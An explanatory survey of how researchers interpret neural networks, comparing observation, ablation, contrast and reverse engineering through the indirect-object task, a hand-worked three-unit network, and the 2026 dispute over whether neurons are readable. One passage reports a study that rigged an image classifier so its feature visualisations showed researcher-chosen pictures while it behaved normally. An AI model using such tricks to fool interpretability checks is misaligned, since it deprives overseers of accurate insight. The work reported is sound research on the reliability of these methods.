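# How Neural Networks Are Explained: Observation, Ablation, Contrast and Reverse Engineering Compared

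## What explaining a neural network involves

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly shifting each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the output. Engineers choose the procedure, the data and the network's general layout, but nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network gets from an input to an answer. Developers almost never know those steps, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is the attempt to recover them after training.

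Researchers explain neural networks in four main ways. They watch what happens inside the network while it runs (observation), take parts out (ablation), compare matched cases (contrast), or try to reconstruct the algorithm (reverse engineering). These methods yield different kinds of evidence, and much confusion in the field comes from mistaking one kind for another.

### The parts of a transformer

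Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

Once training has ended, the weights stay the same from one sentence to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, so they change with every sentence. A neuron is a small unit of this computation that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation.

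At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions. If h is the residual stream on entry, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) for a block of neurons that works on each token position separately. Because each step only adds, the final vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that every head and every MLP has written, setting aside a rescaling step. That is convenient for anyone who wants to know how much a single head contributed to a single logit.

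Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, then normalises the results into attention weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when the attention weight on that word's position is high. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of the work in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

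A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as whether a word is a person's name or whether a name has occurred before. Early researchers hoped to find a neuron for each feature, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note the same of attention heads. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction in activation space, a fixed combination of many neurons' values along which the property varies. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Superposition has considerable support, but polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language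 models.

### The indirect-object task

A small task called indirect object identification recurs throughout this literature. A model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary" as the next word. John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task as a test case, with sentences generated from 15 templates using random names, places and objects.

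They measured success mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive logit difference means that the right name is ahead. The softmax converts a difference between logits into a ratio between probabilities, so a logit difference of d puts the odds of "Mary" against "John" at e^d to 1. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%. Since the wrong name takes so little of the remainder, most of it must go to other words.

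Whether performance counts as good therefore depends on the measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model's accuracy on the task as roughly 80%, presumably because accuracy requires the right answer to beat every other word in the vocabulary, not just one rival. The logit difference does not measure whether the model was about to produce a name at all. This is an advantage for many purposes, because the effect of a component that makes both names more likely by the same amount cancels out, leaving only the choice between them. But a component that raises the logit for "Mary" can look the same as one that lowers the logit for "John".

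The task is popular because it is convenient. The answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score, and an experimenter can vary the names or the setting without changing the grammar. A person can also state a rule that solves it. Wang and colleagues give this one: find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They then proposed a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections, in which 26 attention heads carry out this rule.

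### Mechanisms, and why prediction falls short of one

What would it take to show that a network really works by such a rule? Philosophers of science have long asked this sort of question, mostly about biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of its examples, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that cross a narrow gap and bind to receptors, which changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Each stage brings about the next. If somebody draws a mechanism as A → B → C but cannot say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation has a gap at that arrow.

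The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) breaks a mechanism down into a phenomenon, the parts, what the parts do, and their organisation. For the indirect-object task, the phenomenon is the preference for "Mary" over "John" in sentences of this form. The parts might be attention heads, neurons or directions, and a part might copy a name from one position to another. The organisation is which head's output feeds which later head, and at which word. Organisation is easy to neglect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a clock with a heap of sand. Rearranging the grains doesn't change the heap's weight, but a clock with its wheels in a different order is no longer a clock. A list of important heads without the connections between them describes the network as if, like the heap, its arrangement didn't matter.

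A model can predict an outcome accurately without explaining it in this sense. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The gas law predicts that a heated gas will expand, but only because it describes what heated gases generally do; the motion of the molecules explains why they expand. Philosophers call a model purely phenomenal if it gives a system's inputs and outputs but leaves out the causal structure between them.

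The same holds for GPT-2 small. Anyone who has seen a few of the test sentences can predict that "Mary" will outscore "John", and will be right 99 times in 100, without knowing anything about the network. Several rules give the right answer in the example above. One is "output the first name in the sentence", but it fails when "Mary and John" becomes "John and Mary", so a simple behavioural test rules it out. It is harder to choose between "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause", because the two rules pick the same name in every sentence that Wang and colleagues generated. Other kinds of sentence might distinguish them. But if two procedures give the same output on every possible input, no behavioural test can show which one a network runs, and one has to look inside the network to find out.

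The opposite mistake is to treat a true description of a network as an explanation of its behavior. This mistake is easier to make with neural networks than with brains because every weight can be inspected. GPT-2 small, for example, could be written out as a single enormous formula that predicts every output exactly. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that this formula would still explain nothing about why the network behaves as it does in a given context, and they call the confusion the re-description fallacy. "It predicts the next token" and "it multiplies matrices" are shorter examples of the same fallacy. Even with full access to the weights, an explanation has to group the arithmetic into parts whose contributions a person can follow, and the grouping has to match what drives the output.

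Philosophers disagree about how much detail this requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanistic model need convey only some of the internal structure, and more detail is not always better. Some philosophers go further and hold that a system's abstract pattern of connections, or a piece of mathematics, can explain its behaviour with little reference to causal details. Prediction is still important in either case. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decisions means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. On that view, a mechanism that supports no new predictions is suspect, which seems right.

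### Present, used, computed with

Claims about a network's internals vary considerably in strength. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to distinguish them in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. For most purposes, three questions about any result are enough: whether the information is present in the activations, whether the network uses it, and how the network computes with it.

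Suppose a researcher records the activations at the last word of the Mary-and-John sentence and trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, to tell which name has occurred twice. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it. Hu and colleagues cite work that found something similar in real models, which encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require.

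To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change it and measure the effect on the output. If removing the record of the repeated name from the activations makes the logit difference collapse, the network was very probably relying on that record. This doesn't directly answer the third question, which is what operation the part performs. Removing a radio's power cord stops the music, even though the cord has no part in selecting the station. Hu and colleagues give another example, from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. An effect on behaviour therefore reflects both the part the experimenter changed and the reaction of the rest of the system.

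A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues, who define the terms this way, propose to test necessity by removing the component. To test sufficiency, they run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, insert the component's activation from an input that has it, and check whether the behaviour appears. Because the rest of the network is still running, this second test shows only that the component is enough when the other components work as usual, which is weaker than the definition requires.

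Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If two heads both copy the right name to the output and each could do the job alone, then each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Testing parts one at a time can therefore be misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did the indirect-object task well, except when they removed the first MLP. When they removed the other eleven together, the model could no longer do the task, so the group is necessary even though no single MLP in it is. In practice both properties also come in degrees, because a logit difference of 3.56 can fall to 2 as well as to zero.

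### Four families of method

Observation means studying a network's activity without changing the network. Researchers may look at the inputs on which a neuron responds most strongly, plot a head's attention pattern, or train a probe. This is the natural way to find out what information is present, and it often gives researchers hypotheses to test with other methods.

Ablation tests what a network can no longer do without a given part. The researcher removes the part's contribution, usually by replacing its activation with a fixed or uninformative value, and measures how much worse the network performs. The result is evidence about whether the network uses the part and, more exactly, whether the part is necessary.

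Researchers use contrast to find which internal difference accounts for a difference in behaviour. They compare two cases that match in everything except the point of interest. For example, changing the second "John" in the example sentence to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer but leaves the place, the drink and the grammar the same, so whatever changes inside the network between the two sentences has to do with which name is repeated. The two cases can also be two models, such as one network before and after further training.

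Reverse engineering is the attempt to work out what algorithm the network runs. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. They contrast this with work that begins with a human concept and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. A reverse engineer begins with the parts and has to allow that their roles may not match any existing human concept. Reverse engineering also draws freely on observation, ablation and contrast.

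Millière and Buckner divide the field differently, into probing, attribution (scoring parts of the input by their influence on the output) and causal intervention. No division is clean, because techniques overlap. The most important example is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces a single activation with the value it took on another sentence, and measures the new logit difference. This is an intervention, like ablation, but what the result means depends on how the two sentences differ. If they differ only in which name is repeated, the swap tests whether the activation carries that fact to the output. When the names, place and grammar all differ, the swap can't isolate which of those differences matters. Because the interpretation depends on this comparison, activation patching belongs with contrast.

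## One small network examined in four ways

The four families of method are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and neither depends on the other. Three hidden units copy the inputs:

h1 = x1, h2 = x1, h3 = x2

The output adds the first two hidden units, with a ceiling of 1:

y = min(1, h1 + h2)

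Nothing reads h3. A network can compute the ceiling with two ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. The expression ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) equals 0 when the sum is 0, 1 when it is 1, and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is 2. Only four inputs are possible:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
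| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row y equals x1. The network copies x1 to the output by two routes and carries x2 along for no purpose.

### Observation

Suppose a researcher can record the hidden units but not change them. A probe with the rule "x2 is 1 if h3 is above 0.5" gets x2 right every time, even though the output does not depend on x2. Trained networks also carry information they do not use, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found on synthetic tasks.

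Correlating the hidden units with the output works better here. It identifies the right two units, because h1 and h2 match y perfectly and h3 is unrelated to it. But this depends on the inputs being independent. If the data contained only (0,0) and (1,1), h3 would match y as well as h1 does.

Even with all four inputs, recordings cannot show how h1 and h2 combine, because the two units are always equal. A second network with the same hidden units could have the output y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which is 1 only when both units are 1. It would produce the same table as the first network, although the first computes "h1 or h2" and the second computes "h1 and h2". To tell them apart, the researcher has to put the hidden units into a state that no input produces.

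### Ablation

Setting h1 to 0 is one way to do that. On the input (1,0), h2 is still 1, so the sum is 1 and y stays at 1. When x1 = 0, h1 was already 0. Ablating h1 therefore does not change y on any input, and neither does ablating h2. Ablating h3 does not change y either, but for a different reason. All three units look equally useless when tested one at a time, but setting h1 and h2 to 0 together lowers y from 1 to 0 whenever x1 = 1.

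Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the standard example of two rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, either of which would have broken it alone.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version of the point with a hand-built model. It has a main path q, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, and its output depends on q + (1 − q)b. When q and b are 0 or 1, this expression equals min(1, q + b), so their model matches this network with h1 as the main path, h2 as the backup and h3 as the irrelevant unit. While the main path is working, the backup and the irrelevant unit have the same activation, and ablating either one has no effect. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in a unit, are also zero for both, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish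 the backup from the irrelevant unit.

The remedy is to remove the main path, then repeat the test. With h1 gone and x1 = 1, removing h2 takes y from 1 to 0, while removing h3 still has no effect. This precaution matters in practice. Gong and colleagues report that removing three important heads from GPT-2 small reduced a logit difference of 2.57 on the indirect-object task by only 0.28, because backup heads compensated.

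The replacement value matters too. Many researchers replace an activation with its average instead of zero, and the average of h1 is 0.5. When x1 = 1, the sum becomes 1.5 and y is still 1. When x1 = 0, the sum and y are both 0.5, but y should be 0. The error comes from inserting 0.5, a value that h1 never takes in the unmodified network. It doesn't show that the network needs h1 on those inputs, because y is correct there when h1 is 0.

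Setting both units to their averages makes their sum always 1, so y = 1 on every input. The output is then wrong only when x1 = 0, whereas setting both units to zero makes it wrong when x1 = 1. A researcher who tested the averages only on inputs with x1 = 1 would conclude that the network needs neither unit.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains this with a scale on which +1 is the value a unit has on the current input, −1 is its value on a matched input of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. Setting h1 to 0 is a dose of −1 (a complete reversal) when x1 = 1 but a dose of +1 (no intervention) when x1 = 0, so zeroing h1 on every input combines two different experiments. Setting h1 to 0.5 is a dose of 0 in both cases.

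In a language model the disagreement can run the other way, with zeroing having the larger effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B because zeroing them had a large effect on questions about capital cities. Together they accounted for 27% of the margin between the right and the wrong answer. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady background signal that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular city.

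### Contrast

To find out what the network does with x1, a researcher can compare two inputs that differ only in x1. The input (1,0) gives hidden activations (1,1,0), and (0,0) gives (0,0,0), so the difference correctly identifies h1 and h2. Comparing (1,1) with (0,0) changes x2 as well. The outputs again differ by 1, but the hidden activations now differ by (1,1,1), which wrongly suggests that h3 is involved. Comparing (0,1) with (0,0) rules h3 out, because h3 changes between those inputs and the output does not.

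A well-matched pair can reveal only what differs between its members. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can locate the parts of a model that deal with which leader is meant, but not a part that detects only that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing on both prompts.

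A difference between activations also doesn't show that the output depends on that difference, but activation patching can test whether it does. Copying h1 from the run on (1,0) into the run on (0,0) changes the hidden units to (1,0,0), and y rises from 0 to 1. Copying h1 from (0,0) into (1,0) changes them to (0,1,0), and y stays at 1. So h1 is sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1. The same is true of h2. Copying h3 from (1,1) into (0,0) leaves y at 0, so this test rules out h3 as a cause of the output even with the badly matched pair.

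The reverse copy of h1 is the same as the earlier zero ablation, because the value copied in is 0. Contrast adds the copy in the other direction. The two results are swapped in the "and" network, where copying h1 from (1,0) into (0,0) does nothing and the reverse copy lowers y to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda use this pair of cases to argue that the two directions of patching test different things. Here, trying both distinguishes two networks that looked identical under observation. Mueller similarly advises injecting activations where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present.

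It would still be wrong to call h1 *the* mechanism, since h2 qualifies equally well. Researchers can easily make this kind of overstatement. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. In some of the papers, researchers used activation patching and then wrote of "the circuit".

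### Reverse engineering

A researcher who can read the weights needs none of these experiments. The output's weights on h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 1 and 0, so no value of h3 can affect the output. Either h1 or h2 alone brings the sum to 1, so each is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because both together bring the sum to 2, which the ceiling reduces to 1. The weights and ceiling also explain the odd result with the average, since 0.5 is below the ceiling and passes through unchanged.

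The weights also let us predict y for untested values of h1 and h2 that no input produces. If both are set to 0.3, y should be 0.6. If they are set to 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is 1.2 and y should be 1. We couldn't have learned this from recordings, or from the description "h1 or h2", which covers only 0 and 1. In the "and" network, y should be 0 when both are set to 0.3.

A network's weights fix its arithmetic, but more than one account of the logic it carries out may fit the same weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search on a small network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of 56 candidate logical formulas for that function, four could be mapped validly onto the network.

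A researcher also can't tell from the weights what x1 stands for, and can learn this only by finding out where the input comes from. x1 might record whether a light is on or whether a name has occurred twice, and the network would be the same in both cases.

### The verdicts, and what changes in a large model

| Method | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Carries x1 | Carries x1 | Carries x2 |
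| Ablation (set to 0) | No effect alone; y falls to 0 if h2 goes too | No effect alone; y falls to 0 if h1 goes too | No effect, alone or with others |
| Contrast (copying between runs) | Sufficient, not necessary | Sufficient, not necessary | Neither |
| Reverse engineering | One of two terms in a sum with a ceiling | The other term | Never read |

These verdicts are compatible, and anyone can check them against the formula for y. For a trained language model nobody has that formula.

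It is also impossible to test every combination of parts in a large network. Three hidden units have 8 subsets, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, before counting any neurons. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of neurons, but only after narrowing the group to 12. In that experiment, small language models answered two-step riddles, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from the first step, where the answer is Simba, usually made the model prefer "Simba". In one model, 4 of the 12 were enough for this riddle. For some riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 riddles where the full group changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. These subsets resemble h1 and h2, although Yavuz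 identified them from the logits and did not check what text each would generate.

It is unclear how often real networks contain redundancy this clean. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model for causes that act at the same time. He wrote that several causes of one outcome usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues have since sorted connections in GPT-2 small into "and", "or" and simple addition (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025). Removing one connection from an "or" group had little effect on the indirect-object task, which fits the pattern of h1 and h2, though there may still have been small effects of the kind Mueller describes.

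Researchers who cannot test every subset can test a sample. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires any subset that includes the important parts to reproduce the network's output on the input in question. The method switches the supposedly unimportant parts partly or wholly off, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that does the most harm. In the small network with x1 = 1, the set containing only h1 passes this test and so does the set containing only h2, so even a strict test of sufficiency can accept more than one answer.

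The small network is also already divided into sensible parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, including that single neurons are the right units to intervene on and that the chosen components cover every causal pathway. A small change to the example shows how the first assumption can fail. If the network stored the inputs in mixed form, as a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, and computed y = min(1, a + b), the output would still be x1 on every input, since a + b = 2·x1. But setting a to 0 would leave y at 1 on the input (1,0) and lower it to 0 on (1,1), so the damage would depend on x2, which has no influence on the intact network's output.

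## Observation: reading neurons and attention patterns

The small network had only four possible inputs, so a table could show everything each hidden unit did. A language model has far too many possible inputs for such a table. Researchers have to choose which texts to examine, and their conclusions about what a neuron responds to depend heavily on that choice.

### How researchers read a neuron

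The simplest approach is to run the network on many texts or images, record a neuron's activation on each, and look at the inputs that activate it most, called top-activating examples. If a neuron's top twenty passages all concern the *Titanic*, researchers label it "Titanic". In 2021 OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* described a neuron in CLIP, a vision system, that responds to an image of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. These images share a theme but hardly any shapes or colours, so a person had to look at them to see the connection.

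Feature visualisation builds an input from scratch instead. Starting from random noise, the researcher calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. If a(x) is the activation on image x and η is a small step size, each round replaces x with

x + η·∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) is the list of those pixel effects. Training works in much the same way, except that here the image changes and the weights stay fixed. The attraction is that the result should show what drives the neuron and not what merely accompanies it. A neuron for dogs and a neuron for dog leads might have similar top photographs, but their visualisations should differ. The method suits images better than text, because a word can't change by a small amount.

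Both methods leave the naming to a person. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a measurement. The researchers used about 63,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to nearly 1,200 concepts, such as "dog" or "wood". A neuron in an image network has a separate activation at each location, so they marked the locations where it was in the top 0.5% of its range and compared these regions with the labelled ones. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

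IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

A neuron with an IoU above 0.04 for some concept counted as a detector of that concept. This threshold is low. If a neuron's most active regions cover 100 pixels and the dogs cover 300, with 16 pixels in common, the IoU is 16/384, or 0.042. The neuron qualifies as a dog detector even though 84% of the pixels in those regions lie outside the dogs. The method also can't find concepts missing from the list.

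In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated both labelling neurons and checking the labels. They gave GPT-4 a few excerpts on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL was most active, with the activation beside each token, and asked for a short label. They then gave GPT-4 only the label and some new excerpts, and had it predict the activation at every token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They repeated this for all 307,200 neurons.

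Of these neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had a label that scored above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). A low score is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 wrote a poor label, or that GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good label.

### What the top examples leave out

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on passages about the *Titanic* and 6 on passages about steam engines, and the collection has a thousand of each. The twenty passages with the highest activations will all be about the *Titanic*, so a researcher who reads only those will miss the neuron's response to steam engines. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a similar real case, a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to steam engines and to stories of other voyages.

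A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations evidently need not fit the rest of its range. Bills and colleagues usually scored labels on five top excerpts and five random ones. When they used only random excerpts, the number of neurons with labels scoring above 0.7 fell from 5,203 to 732. Part of the drop may be noise, since a neuron barely activates on most random text, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure.

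The choice of text collection also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early transformer. They collected the ten most activating sentences for each neuron from each of four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. Annotators often saw a clear pattern within one source, but a different pattern for the same neuron in another. A researcher who used only one source would often have had a convincing label and no sign that it didn't hold in the others. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons. One reason is that each source covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and the sentences at one extreme of a slice tend to resemble each other, whatever the neuron does elsewhere.

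Feature visualisation does not depend on choosing a collection of examples, but the images it produces are unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues exploited this difference. They built circuits into an image classifier that responded one way to natural images and another way to the synthetic images produced during optimisation. The classifier behaved normally on photographs, while the visualisations showed whatever picture the researchers had chosen.

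A rigged network doesn't prove that ordinary training produces anything similar, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody had tampered with processed visualisations very differently from natural images of the same class. A visualisation therefore shows one input that strongly excites a neuron, but a photograph may excite the same neuron for a different reason.

### Are neurons readable after all?

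These failures and the many polysemantic neurons led much of the field to give up on single neurons. Researchers turned to learned features, usually from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to express activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped start the 2023 labelling project, published an essay arguing that this shift was a mistake.

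His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described it as polysemantic because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases matter most because a person can find a common theme in almost any handful of pictures, but "V shape" also predicts which animals the neuron should ignore. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

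Cammarata attributes most other apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to inputs related to its original one, then to inputs related to those, as training goes on. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He blames InceptionV1's architecture for its illegible late layers. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

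The "diy" case shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Its history explains the combination, so the neuron is not an arbitrary mixture. But someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". The neuron has one meaning if a common origin is enough, but several if a meaning has to be a rule that predicts new cases.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

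Hindustan Times reports that in the essay, Cammarata used modern AI tools to help judge 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons and found that about 70% had one main meaning, compared with 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

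The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same neurons, with a sampling error of only about 4 percentage points either way, but they measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose label allowed GPT-4 to predict their activations to a set standard, while the 70% is the share judged to have one main meaning. A neuron with one main meaning can still get a bad label from a 2023 model, or that meaning may predict its weaker activations badly. Isolating the effect of better tools would require rerunning the 2023 scoring with a current model and the same threshold.

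The unit being counted also changes with Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such models multiplies two signals, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is counted separately as a pole. A neuron that responds positively to football and negatively to tax law would therefore count as two units that each respond to one topic, instead of one unit that responds to two unrelated topics. GPT-2's neurons have almost no negative range, so this distinction hardly matters for them. The newsletter writer thezvi, who thinks the essay is important, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

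Cammarata says the share depends on how far down a neuron's range one looks and on what counts as one thing. He gives the number mainly because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without it, and he thinks it matters more to explain why one neuron responds to several things.

### Objections, and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay too readily counts neurons as having a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee about the rest, including what it does in combination with other neurons. This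 objection would hold even if the 90% figure were exactly right.

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and makes the more modest claim that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the important activations of a typical neuron have a small set of functions that a short description can capture.

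In one test, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so even a label as loose as "shipwrecks" would separate *Titanic* passages from the rest almost perfectly. Two other tests are harder to pass with a vague label. When they ablated a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the reversible damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. They also used descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify what excites a neuron most.

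These descriptions mostly ignore weaker activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue matter little. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons and leaves the others idle. Within the chosen groups, removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original figure also left out a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, inneratom-ai calculates that Tigges and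 colleagues kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. So each neuron may be readable while an account of a single prediction still runs to hundreds of thousands of them. The post doesn't test the 90% claim, though its authors plan to.

There is also evidence that reading one neuron at a time misses some features. Work that followed *Zoom In* had found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports using sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill these gaps and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Even if a transformer's neurons were readable, that would not make the rest of it readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but still expects something like superposition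 in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater.

### What a neuron writes

Every method so far describes a neuron by the inputs that activate it. An MLP neuron also changes the residual stream by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The same addition may be useful for two inputs that look unrelated.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its outputs show a single function. Its automated label, which was written from the inputs, doesn't mention "John".

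In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a rate per case, not a share of neurons, so it can't be compared with the 90%. But it suggests that some of the polysemanticity in earlier studies came from reading only the input side.

### Attention patterns

An attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, while the head's effect depends on what it writes. The pattern looks easier to read than a neuron because each weight belongs to a word, but two heads with the same pattern can have opposite effects. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit, and others that attend to "Mary" and lower it.

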